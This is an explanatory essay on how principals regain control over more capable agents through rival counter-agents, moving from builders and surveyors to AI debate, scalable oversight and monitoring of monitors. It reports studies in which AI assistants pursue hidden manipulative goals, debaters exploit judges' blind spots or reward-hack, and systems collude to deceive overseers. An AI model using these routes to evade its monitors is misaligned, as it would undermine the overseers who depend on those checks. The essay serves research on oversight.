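# Regaining Control of Capable Agents by Recruiting Their Rivals

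## What it means to regain control through a second agent

A homeowner who hires a builder to add an extension usually cannot judge the work. She can see that the walls are up, but not whether the foundations are deep enough or whether the beam over the new opening will hold the floor above it. If she suspects the builder of cutting corners, she could spend years learning the trade herself, or she could hire a surveyor. In Britain, the Joint Contracts Tribunal's standard home-owner contract has one version for owners who appoint a consultant, such as a surveyor, to oversee the work and another for owners who do not (Lupton and Stellakis, 2022, *Selecting the most appropriate building contract for a small domestic project*).

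The surveyor may give the owner far more say over her own house without teaching her anything about building. People who have handed power to someone more capable have often turned to a second agent in the same way. Shareholders back activist investors against a company's managers, deposed monarchs have returned with the help of rival nobles, and governments hire consultants to cut their dependence on contractors. This sometimes returns control to the people who lost it, but it can also just put someone else in charge.

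### Principals, agents and counter-agents

Economists call the owner in this story the principal and the builder the agent. A principal is a person or group that holds the formal right to a power and has someone else use it on their behalf. An agent is the more capable or better informed party to whom the principal has delegated that power. The surveyor is a counter-agent, a second capable party that the principal recruits to inform on the agent, contest its decisions or replace it.

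The principal is the party entitled to decide, whether or not it is the most skilled. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems that write software, argues that a project's choices belong to its owners, who answer for its costs and risks, even if an AI system foresees the results of a choice more accurately than all the engineers do.

Capable agents are hard to supervise for two reasons, which the economist Kenneth Arrow separated. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) describes a hidden-action problem as one in which the principal cannot observe what the agent does and sees only a result that depends partly on luck. A damp wall may mean that the builder skimped on the waterproofing or that the winter was unusually wet. In a hidden-knowledge problem, the principal may see the action but lacks the information to judge whether it was the right one. An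 owner may watch the builder replace every joist in the floor without knowing whether replacing two would have been enough. Arrow's standard case is a patient who goes to a physician because the physician knows more, and who for that reason cannot check how diligent the physician has been.

One remedy is to make the agent bear the consequences. If the builder guaranteed the house for fifty years and could pay for any failure, the owner would hardly need to watch him. Arrow notes that this fails once the risks are large compared with the agent's wealth, as they usually are when the stakes are high. That leaves monitoring, by which he means any information the principal has beyond the outcome. If a further observation $y$, such as a surveyor's report, carries information about the hidden action $a$ that the outcome $x$, such as the state of a wall, does not, the principal can write a better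 contract by making payment depend on both $x$ and $y$. The report can be imperfect, but it adds nothing if the surveyor merely repeats what the builder told him.

### Formal and real authority

The owner still has the right to decide. She can refuse a proposal, withhold approval or end the contract, but in practice she agrees to nearly everything the builder suggests. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds a theory on the difference between formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the right.

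In their model a principal and an agent each try to learn which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability $E$ and the agent with probability $e$, and both can raise their chances at a cost. The principal's favourite project is worth $B$ to her. If the agent's favourite goes ahead instead, she can expect only $\alpha B$, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. When the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. When she is not, she approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because a blind choice of her own could easily be worse. Her expected payoff is

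$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E),$$

where $g_P(E)$ is the cost to her of finding things out. The middle term is the rubber stamp. In those cases the agent has real authority although the principal holds all the formal authority, and she is behaving quite sensibly in letting him have it.

Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't include a surveyor, but one is easy to add as a way of raising $E$. Suppose $B$ is 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the owner has a 10% chance of working out her best plan, and the builder has a 90% chance of working out his. Leaving costs aside, her expected payoff is 42.4. If a reliable surveyor raises her chance to 60%, her expected payoff rises to 74.4. She will probably lose some of that gain, since an agent who expects the principal to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. If the builder's chance fell to 40%, her expected payoff would be 66.4, still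 well above the original 42.4.

The weak point in that calculation is the word "reliable". An owner who takes the surveyor's advice but cannot follow his reasons has not raised $E$. She has replaced the $\alpha$ that describes her agreement with the builder with one that describes her agreement with the surveyor, so real authority has moved from the builder to the surveyor rather than to her.

Formal authority is still worth something to an ignorant principal. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if one possible project would be a disaster and the agent has verifiable evidence, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her that his proposal is not the disastrous one. This lets her avoid the worst project, though it cannot get her the one she likes best.

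Several ordinary conditions shift real authority towards the agent even when the principal keeps the formal rights. A principal with too many matters to oversee endorses many projects she would have rejected on a closer look. When a decision is urgent, she checks it briefly or not at all. When many principals share the benefit of checking, as shareholders do, each tends to leave the work to the others. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management decisions, adds that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep final approval.

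Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse his decision afterwards at a cost $c$. She will do so only when the decision harms her by more than $c$. Their examples include impeachment, company takeovers and proxy fights, in which a dissident investor and a company's management compete for shareholders' votes. The agent can therefore do the principal up to $c$ of harm without being reversed. A counter-agent who lowers $c$ reduces the harm the agent can get away with, even if the principal never reverses anything.

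### Two routes back to control

A principal who has lost real authority can try to recover it by regaining her own ability to judge or do the delegated work, or by recruiting a counter-agent.

Restored competence is attractive because the principal need not trust anyone new. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes it for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or code that AI systems had largely produced, and the people responsible would have to explain it without AI assistance, much as a doctoral candidate defends a thesis. If they could not, work on that piece would stop until they could. They would have to show a thorough understanding of the design and of how the implementation behaves. They would not be expected to explain the root causes of an AI model's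 behaviour, because the field as a whole does not understand them, so even a successful audit would leave a gap in their understanding.

Delegation also erodes the competence that this route depends on. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) similarly argues that losing human expertise to AI makes it harder for a public agency to renegotiate or revoke the delegation. The counter-agent therefore becomes more attractive by comparison the longer a principal waits.

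Many people prefer the counter-agent from the start. In research on house buyers, RICS's *Consumer views of home surveys* describes "cognitive outsourcing", in which buyers hand responsibility for the relevant expertise to someone they trust. (RICS is the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, the profession's British body, so it has an interest in the finding.)

The two routes can be combined. A good surveyor explains his findings, so an owner who has read three of his reports will ask the builder better questions. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* proposes another combination, in which people check only a short, stable list of decisions that changes to a program must respect, instead of reading every change, and machines check the changes against the list. The human reviewer then needs some competence, but much less than doing the work requires.

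### What a counter-agent can do

The lightest job for a counter-agent is to tell the principal what the agent has done or is trying to do, and leave the decision to the principal. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI version of this with 120 people, who talked through decisions such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in with an AI assistant. In some conversations the assistant had a hidden goal, such as steering the participant towards a fund with a high broker fee. Without a second model present, the assistant achieved this goal 65.4% of the time. When a second AI model read the conversation and sent the participant private warnings, the rate fell to 30.4%, although the second model was weaker than the assistant and could not block anything.

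A counter-agent can also contest the agent's decisions, but it needs some authority of its own to do so. A surveyor who administers a building contract can refuse to certify a payment until the builder fixes a fault, and the builder then has to respond to the surveyor whether or not the owner understands the fault. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a limited form of this power for AI. An overseeing component could deny or narrow another system's action, or demand further approval for it, but only the responsible person could approve it, so a mistaken or disloyal overseer could obstruct the work but not authorise anything.

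Finally, the counter-agent can replace the agent. The owner dismisses the builder, and the surveyor runs the project to completion. RICS lists this among the services its members offer, along with giving an expert assessment and representing the owner. Replacement removes an agent who has become intolerable, but the owner again depends on a more capable party whose work she cannot judge, and she no longer has a counter-agent.

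In practice the jobs run into each other. An adviser whose advice the principal always takes is making the decisions, whatever his title.

### Three questions about any counter-agent

*Is the counter-agent independent of the agent?* A surveyor who gets most of his work through a builder's recommendations has reason to go easy on that builder. When agent and counter-agent cooperate against the principal, openly or tacitly, this is called collusion. Independence can also fail without ill will. If both men learned the same wrong rule about drainage from the same master, the surveyor will pass the builder's bad drains in good faith. Mistakes that both make on the same cases more often than chance would produce are called correlated errors. AI systems can fail in both ways, so *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that an overseer should run on a different model from the system it oversees. Developers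 do not always do this. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher on reading the output of Astra, the company's own model: "we have really no choice but to ask another astra".

When two agents disagree, the principal must judge which is right, even though she is less capable than either. If a surveyor condemns a house's foundations and the builder defends them, the owner may judge well if one of them can point to a crack she can see, and badly if the dispute depends on soil mechanics. Participants in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues faced this problem whenever the assistant was honest. The warning model sometimes raised false alarms, and in the hiring task it too often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths for manipulation. With warnings on, honest assistants led people to the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. Participants still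 rated their trust in the warning model 3.9 out of 5. On balance it helped them a good deal, but some of them followed it when it was wrong.

*Can the principal dismiss the counter-agent afterwards?* The house owner is well placed to do so because institutions stronger than either expert support her. Under RICS's *JCT Homeowner Rules*, the adjudication procedure for her disputes with the builder also covers her disputes with her consultant, the surveyor. A firm that RICS regulates must also have a complaints procedure and submit to outside dispute resolution. Without these institutions, her right to dismiss the surveyor is only formal authority. It becomes real if she can find another surveyor or manage without one, and if he has not made himself indispensable in the meantime.

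### Why AI raises the matter

AI models already outperform most people at many tasks, and the people who delegate to them are losing the ability to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's most complex and open-ended engineering problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case it took about two hours to diagnose a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of computing jobs and confirm a fix, which would normally take an engineer two or three days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues, who expect the volume to be too much for human reviewers to check long before the content becomes too difficult for experts. Other models therefore do much of the checking.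 Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes teams of AI reviewers that read nearly every proposed change to the company's software. After they were introduced, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and a person still approves the changes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a model-based reviewer and an investigative AI agent that look for misbehaviour by the company's own models before human staff respond.

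Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. Its meaning has shifted slightly. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making good use of limited human attention when training AI, whereas in 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Some methods give the overseer more time or computing power and involve no rival. Others recruit a counter-agent, for instance by having two capable systems argue against each other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both kinds and warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems.

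## Formal results on rival experts before a less informed judge

Economists and computer scientists have both tried to prove when an argument between two experts leads a less informed judge to the right answer. The judge can be a human or an AI, and is weaker than the experts it decides between. Most of the economic models concern what experts choose to find out and reveal. The computer scientists have worked mainly on how little of an expert's reasoning the judge has to check.

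### Experts who can hide facts but cannot invent them

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the conventional belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The experts in its model know the truth and must prove whatever they say, so they can be vague but cannot lie. For example, a seller whose product has a quality of 6 on a scale from 1 to 10 can say nothing or prove that it is "at least 6" or "at least 3", but he cannot prove that it is "at least 8".

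A sophisticated buyer needs only one such seller and no rival, because she assumes the worst that his statement allows. If he proves "at least 3", she treats the product as a 3, so a seller with a 10 will prove it. Silence then means 9 or less, so a seller with a 9 will prove that, and the same reasoning applies down the scale until every seller reveals everything. But this buyer already knows which qualities matter, which way the seller wants to push her, and that he could have proved more if there had been more to prove.

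A naive buyer who is told "at least 6" supposes that anything from 6 to 10 is equally likely and pays for an 8. Suppose a rival knows the product equally well and gains when the buyer thinks less of it. The rival proves that its quality is "at most 6". Only 6 fits both statements, so the buyer learns the truth without suspecting anyone or knowing anyone's motives. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can reveal the truth in this way when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. It can also work when the judge's aim is the parties' own welfare, because a mistaken decision then leaves one of them worse off, and that party has a reason to speak.

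Suppose, though, that both sellers' products contain the same pump, which fails after two years and lowers the value of either product by 3 points. Neither seller mentions it. The naive buyer still infers a value of 6 from their other statements, and pays that much for a product worth 3. A sophisticated buyer who had heard of pump failures would demand proof that the pump was sound and treat silence as an admission. If she had never heard of them, she would not know what to ask, however suspicious she was. Milgrom and Roberts therefore conclude that competition is not generally sufficient for a judge who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, and that in many settings she needs both competition and scepticism.

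A rival can make up for what the judge doesn't know only where the rivals' interests diverge. The house owner's builder and surveyor disagree about the builder's workmanship, but both earn their fees only if she builds an extension, so neither has much reason to tell her that she doesn't need one.

Experts in real disputes can often lie, but doing so takes resources. In the model in *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), bigger lies take more resources, as when a manager takes staff off productive work to fabricate data. The only efficient, minimal and collusion-robust way to consult experts in this model is to hear from agents with opposed interests in public, one after the other.

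### Why opposed advocates search harder

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the experts already know the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered who will make the effort to find them, and gave a reason to prefer two partisans to one neutral investigator.

A town council is reviewing a speed limit. Evidence about accidents would support lowering it, and evidence about delays would support raising it. If both kinds turn up, or neither, the limit stays the same. Each line of inquiry costs £2,400 and has a 40% chance of finding evidence. The council cannot see how hard anyone looked, so it pays according to its decision.

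With two advocates, the council promises each £10,000 if the decision goes his way. An advocate wins when he finds evidence and his opponent does not, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. His expected reward is therefore £2,400, which equals the cost of his inquiry and is just enough to make him look. The council gets both inquiries for £4,800 on average.

A single neutral investigator has to earn his reward when the limit changes in either direction. If he looks into one side only, the chance of a change is 40%. If he looks into both, it is 48%, because the second inquiry may turn up evidence that cancels the first. The second inquiry therefore adds only 8 percentage points to his chance of being paid, and the council must offer £30,000 to make it worth his while. His expected pay is then £14,400, three times the cost of the work. In general, if an inquiry costs $K$ and succeeds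 with probability $x$, the reward $w$ must satisfy

$$w \ge \frac{K}{x(1-2x)},$$

and once $x$ reaches one half, no reward is large enough. Paying him when the limit stays put doesn't help, because he can earn that money by doing nothing. He has other temptations too. If he finds evidence on one side first, he will want to stop, and if he finds evidence on both, he will want to hide half of it.

An advocate hides evidence that hurts his cause, but his opponent is looking for the same evidence. The later *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents when contracts reward the information itself as well as the decision. In *Sequential Advocacy* (2003), advocates who search at the same time lose or gain interest as they learn what the other has found, so the principal has to overpay them. Having them search in turn is cheaper, but it delays the decision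 or leaves some evidence unfound.

The arithmetic only works if the advocates remain opponents. If they pooled their rewards, they would drop one inquiry, since it costs £2,400 and adds only £800 to their expected joint earnings. They would then behave like the single investigator. The council must also be able to understand the evidence. An accident record is fairly easy to interpret, but in many disputes the evidence is a long technical argument that the judge cannot fully check, even when both sides have presented all of it.

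### Finding the false step among a trillion

Computer scientists have a precise answer for one kind of long reasoning, the run of a computer program. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) considers a client with a weak computer who gives a large calculation to several powerful servers and trusts none of them. With two servers, the method works roughly as follows.

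1. The client sends both servers the same program and the same input. If their results match, she accepts the result.
2. If the results differ, she asks each server for the state of its machine, meaning essentially the contents of its memory, halfway through the run.
3. If the two states match, she looks for the dispute in the second half. If they differ, she looks in the first half.
4. She halves that stretch again, and goes on halving until a single step remains. The servers agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it.
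5. She carries out the step herself and rejects the server that got it wrong.

Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a run of $2^{40}$ steps, about 1.1 trillion, needs about 40 rounds. The memory may be too large for the client to read, so the servers send her a short fingerprint of it, computed with a collision-resistant hash function, for which nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. For the one step left in dispute, a server shows her the few memory cells that the step uses and proves that they match the fingerprint both sides have accepted.

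The client is sure to get the right answer if at least one server is honest and nobody can break the hash function. She does not need to know which server is honest, and the honest server needs no skill at persuasion. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs called Quin, tested it on live cloud servers and found it practical and efficient for both the client and the servers.

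If every server returns the same wrong result, whether through collusion or a shared fault, the client accepts it at the first step without checking further. The client must also know which program she wants to run, because the procedure cannot detect that the servers have faithfully run the wrong one.

A dispute about foundations does not come with a list of steps that are each simple enough for the owner to carry out. Research on AI debate largely aims to get the same kind of guarantee for questions that involve human judgement.

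### Debate before a limited judge

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to assess directly, and supported it with a theorem about which problems a judge with little computing power could settle.

An adviser working alone can help such a judge with any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as drawing up a timetable without clashes. Irving and colleagues proved that with two debaters and enough rounds, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time.

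A board game of limited length shows where the extra power comes from. An adviser who says that White can force a win may have no short proof, because the claim covers every reply Black could make. In a debate, one debater plays White and the other plays Black. The judge follows that one game, checks that the moves are legal and sees who wins. If both play perfectly, the debater who was right about the position wins. Irving and colleagues call these complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

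A single untrusted expert can sometimes achieve as much. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that when a computation is written out in full mathematical detail, one prover can convince a weak checker of anything in PSPACE by answering the checker's questions. But these methods require a full description of every part of the computation, and nobody can write one for human judgement. If the computation includes a question such as whether a passage in a contract is acceptable, the checker can only ask a person and record the answer. A second debater solves this problem by directing the judge to the exact question on which the two disagree. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for all computations of this kind.

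The judge may have to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits she needs, using a technique called cross-examination that goes back to work by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation. The other, Bob, points to one operation that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs, and checks whether the result follows. For a calculation with $s$ operations, she reads at most

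$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. That is about 43 for a trillion operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the cost for a million-bit input at around 20 queries. They also prove that no debate can do much better than this on a question whose answer depends on every bit of the input.

These debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which operation is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list extending their result to debaters with realistic limits as an open problem. Such limits have been the main theoretical difficulty for debate in general since 2020.

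### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described what researchers now call the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can sometimes produce an argument with a flaw that an equally capable opponent cannot find.

Suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She splits all the possible factors into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. If all million claims were true, the number would be prime. A quick standard test shows Bob that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so he knows that one of Alice's claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody has published a practical way to do that at this size. If he picks a range at random, his chance of finding the false claim is one in a million.

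In this case Bob could still win by explaining the test to the judge. On most questions, an expert who is convinced that something is wrong has no such short proof, so the judge sees only a long argument and an opponent who cannot refute it. If she accepts unrefuted arguments, Alice wins with a false one, but if she rejects them, an honest debater with a long and correct argument loses.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers a partial solution. It represents the task as a procedure that occasionally asks a person for a judgement, and it requires the procedure to be short enough for the debaters to carry out in full. Bob can then follow every step and see where Alice departs from it, and the person has to answer very few questions. This restriction rules out many of the problems that made debate attractive. If an argument splits each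 claim into $q$ parts, $d$ times in a row, the debaters must work through about $q^d$ pieces, which soon becomes impossible.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers more problems. Alice again breaks her claim into parts, but instead of having to say which part is false, Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to pick an estimate and dispute it. This works if the answer to the original question is stable, meaning that tiny errors in the parts do not change it. The guarantee is weaker in two respects. It holds on average over many questions, so it allows some wrong verdicts. It also ensures only that each dishonest strategy of Alice's has a winning reply, which may depend on her strategy in complicated ways.

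Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In their example, an AI researcher defends a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept it if most of the correct published papers support it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the assumption lacks a majority, she must have misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counts in her favour. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her each time he picks one of those papers at random. After ten picks, her chance of escaping is under 6%.

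If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, one misdescribed paper is enough to make her wrong, and Bob may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let him object to an argument this fragile, and Alice then loses. Their measure of fragility, fractional block sensitivity ($\rho$), is 4 for the two-thirds majority and 50 for the bare majority. If every part of an argument must be true, $\rho$ equals the number of parts, so Alice's argument about the prime would have a $\rho$ of a million.

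The debate continues inside whichever part Bob has picked. After $d$ levels it reaches a claim simple enough for a person to judge, and a false original claim loses with probability of at least

$$\rho^{-d}.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, a single debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, so the debaters would have to repeat it about 3,000 times to catch one with 95% probability. That is a very small share of the roughly 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of an argument with 99 parts at each level. But checking a single claim still takes about 3,000 human judgements, whereas a few dozen bits suffice when the debaters have unlimited power. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by consulting it.

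In this protocol, Bob needs to understand the structure of Alice's argument well enough to measure its fragility and choose a part at random. He never has to work out whether any of her claims is true. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. An honest Alice, however, must find an argument that is both correct and robust. A 1,000-step mathematical proof in which every step is essential would be extremely fragile by this measure.

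The judge may not need a rival at all if the argument is robust, meaning that a small share of wrong human answers would not change the result. Chen and colleagues built methods for a single prover that work under this condition. If the result survives errors in 1% of the answers, the checker needs about a hundred spot checks. The two results differ somewhat in scope, since Chen and colleagues need the whole computation fixed in advance, while the debaters of Li and colleagues build their argument as they go. But both rely mainly on random inspection, much as Milgrom and Roberts's sophisticated buyer relied mainly on scepticism.

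### When the judge makes mistakes

These theorems define the right answer as the one that follows from the judge's own answers to the small questions, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. A successful debate leads the judge to the conclusion she would have reached if she had had time to answer every small question herself, including the ones she would have got wrong.

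Occasional random slips do little damage, because the judge can ask again or consult several people. Systematic errors are more serious, because a debater can learn where they occur. Suppose a judge is reliably wrong about one small question in a thousand. If each round offers ten parts to choose from, six rounds lead to a million possible final questions, and she is wrong about roughly a thousand of them. A dishonest challenger needs to steer the debate to only one of these. Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in 2026 that dishonest debaters could win in this way, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They suggest using a jury, but its members must have different blind spots, because a majority vote preserves a shared bias however many members there are.

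Training gives debaters an incentive to look for such weaknesses. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed rating a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. Even in their simple model, debaters have an incentive to confuse the judge or stall. Experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also suggest that debate training appears to lead debaters to exploit the judge by default unless the designers restrict them. The judge may also miss a flaw that the honest side has found. In transcripts examined for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the losing debater had often identified the error correctly, but the AI judge failed to use it.

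Zhang and colleagues add human error to the theory for a person who questions a single AI system. In their example, a conference organiser checks a timetable by picking requirements at random, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and rejects the timetable at the first failure. If one requirement in twenty is violated, an organiser who makes no mistakes will still miss the problem in fifty checks about 8% of the time. But if she mistakes 2% of satisfied requirements for violations, she will reject a faultless timetable 64% of the time. More checks make her less likely to accept a bad timetable but more likely to reject a good one. Zhang and colleagues show that for some tasks no number of checks keeps both error rates low enough, and that many small checks can succeed where one large check with the same total effort would be too demanding.

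### What the guarantees take for granted

In each of these models, someone has the means and a reason to reveal the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that this holds for debate, which requires two equally capable AI systems with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. Rewarding only the winner makes the debaters compete for the judge's verdict, which favours honesty only if, as Irving and colleagues assumed, lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that advanced systems might collaborate to deceive the judge.

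How closely the counter-agent must match the agent varies widely. A server must be able to run the entire program, and a cross-examiner without other help must find the one wrong operation among all the program's operations. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the challenger can know much less about the subject than the debater it challenges. A principal may therefore be able to use a weaker counter-agent that she trusts more, provided the agent must argue in a form that random checks can test.

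The judge needs some competence of her own in every case. The buyer must understand what the two sellers have proved, and the client must be able to carry out one step of the program. In debate, the judge has to answer the final small question correctly, and exposing a flaw "is useful only if the judge recognizes it as such" (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). She also has to decide whether the parts of an argument, if true, would settle the original claim. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees at the start on the rule for deciding this, and that a person can easily verify the rule. A judge can easily count the papers for and against a statistical assumption, but she needs some knowledge of the field to see why a majority should settle the matter.

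The models also assume that the judge's verdict takes effect immediately. The buyer can refuse to buy and the client can discard a result, so both have what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over the outcome, as well as formal authority. A principal who depends on the agent for everything else may recognise a bad answer and still be unable to refuse it.

A judge who lacks the small competence these procedures require could ask a third expert to supply it, for instance by having another server carry out the disputed step. The result is then only as reliable as that expert, whom she can check no better than the first two.

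## Formal results on who monitors the monitor

Hiring a counter-agent gives the principal a second party to worry about. The surveyor may write his report without looking at the foundations, or the builder may pay him to say they are sound. If the owner sends another surveyor to check his work, that surveyor can also be lazy or take a bribe, and so can anyone she sends after that.

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards whom husbands set over their wives. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) remarked that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", but he thought that real societies often manage without one. For example, voters can remove an official who tolerates corrupt subordinates. In another example, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set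 up a sting operation, which helped their own careers. Hurwicz also relied on "intervenors", people who are ethically opposed to corruption and have enough power or standing to restrain others. The formal models are mostly about how much a principal can achieve without such people.

### Questions whose answers the principal already knows

Suppose a hotel owner employs a cleaner and a supervisor to inspect the rooms. Only the supervisor knows whether he has looked. If the owner pays him a fixed wage, he can stay in his office and report that all is well. If she pays him a bonus for each uncleaned room he reports, he can make up reports without inspecting any rooms.

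*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) proposes that the owner sometimes secretly tell the cleaner to shirk. She then knows what an honest supervisor would report and can pay him for getting it right. In a simplified version, she orders shirking on 10% of days, and an inspection takes the supervisor £1 worth of effort. He earns £20 for reporting shirking on a day when she ordered it, and loses £5 for reporting it on any other day.

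| What the supervisor does | Average daily gain |
|---|---|
| Inspects and reports what he finds | 0.1 × £20 − £1 = £1 |
| Always reports shirking, without inspecting | 0.1 × £20 − 0.9 × £5 = −£2.50 |
| Always reports work, without inspecting | £0 |

The supervisor earns the most by inspecting. The owner cannot tell a false accusation from a true report that the cleaner shirked without orders, so the supervisor would lose £5 for either. He still reports what he finds because he expects the cleaner to obey, and so takes an uncleaned room as a sign that the owner ordered it. The cleaner obeys because he earns his wage only if the supervisor confirms his work.

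Rarer tests require larger rewards. If the owner orders shirking on only 1% of days, a £20 reward is worth 20p a day to a supervisor who inspects, which doesn't cover his £1 of effort. She would have to offer more than £100. She can therefore have the cleaner work as close to every day as she likes, but only if there is no limit on what she can pay. Rahman notes that the test can sometimes be free. For instance, the owner could tell the worker to change the colour of his socks and ask the monitor what colour they are.

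Many organisations already use tests of this kind. The US Transportation Security Administration has superimposed images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens, and investigators from the Government Accountability Office have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the patrols. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, has mixed images of known quality into the ones workers grade.

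Rahman also proves a general result for any number of workers and monitors with finitely many choices. Whatever the parties' preferences, the principal can get arbitrarily close to the behaviour she wants exactly when every act of disobedience would change the pattern of reports under some behaviour by the others, even behaviour that occurs only rarely. This condition applies to departures from what she wants most of the time. She does not have to detect every departure from the occasional monitoring, and this is how Rahman stops the regress. The owner can use her tests to make a supervisor's shortcut unprofitable if it changes the reports, and a shortcut that never changes them gives her the same information as a proper inspection. For example, nobody needs to watch a supervisor who checks only the bin if its state always shows him whether the cleaner has done the room.

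Testing a monitor with planted faults is attractive for a principal with little expertise, because she knows the answer without inspecting anything. But she can only test for faults she knows how to arrange. A house owner could have the builder leave out a strip of insulation, but she could not plant a structural fault she had never heard of. A surveyor who could tell the planted faults from the real ones could also pass every test while ignoring the real ones.

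The contract also depends on secrecy. If the cleaner tells the supervisor each morning what the owner has ordered, neither has to do any work. Rahman calls this a notable weakness. He finds payments that remove the cleaner's reason to give the information away, but they cannot stop the supervisor from buying it. With a second worker, he says, the owner can write a contract that withstands collusion.

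Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, points out another weakness, that the principal and the worker may collude against the monitor. Rahman's main model assumes that everyone can verify the secret orders afterwards. Where they can't, Rahman suggests asking the worker whether he worked, but this gives the principal a reason to bribe him to lie. In the hotel example, the owner owes the supervisor £20 if he correctly reports shirking that she ordered. If she and the cleaner both deny the order, she instead collects £5 from the supervisor, so she and the cleaner have £25 to share. A supervisor who expects this has no reason to inspect.

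### Making bribes expensive

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) focused on coalitions within an organisation and argued that they can considerably reduce supervisory effort and communication. Many later studies of collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise build on the version he published in 1986.

A principal can prevent a bribe by making honesty worth more to the monitor, but this may be very expensive. Ortner and Chassang analyse the cost in *Making Corruption Harder* (2017), using a model that fits an environmental agency, a factory and an inspector. Suppose the factory would gain £40,000 by dumping its waste, and a prosecution would cost it £100,000. The inspector sees what the factory does and can destroy the evidence. The agency discovers one false report in four, and then dismisses the inspector.

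If inspectors never took bribes, the agency would not have to pay them extra, since a factory that dumped waste would be sure to lose more than it gained. Because they do, the agency must pay each inspector a premium over what he could earn elsewhere, which he would lose if dismissed. The smallest bribe an inspector will accept is a quarter of that premium, so the agency must pay every inspector a premium of £160,000 to raise the bribe to £40,000 and leave the factory with no profit from dumping.

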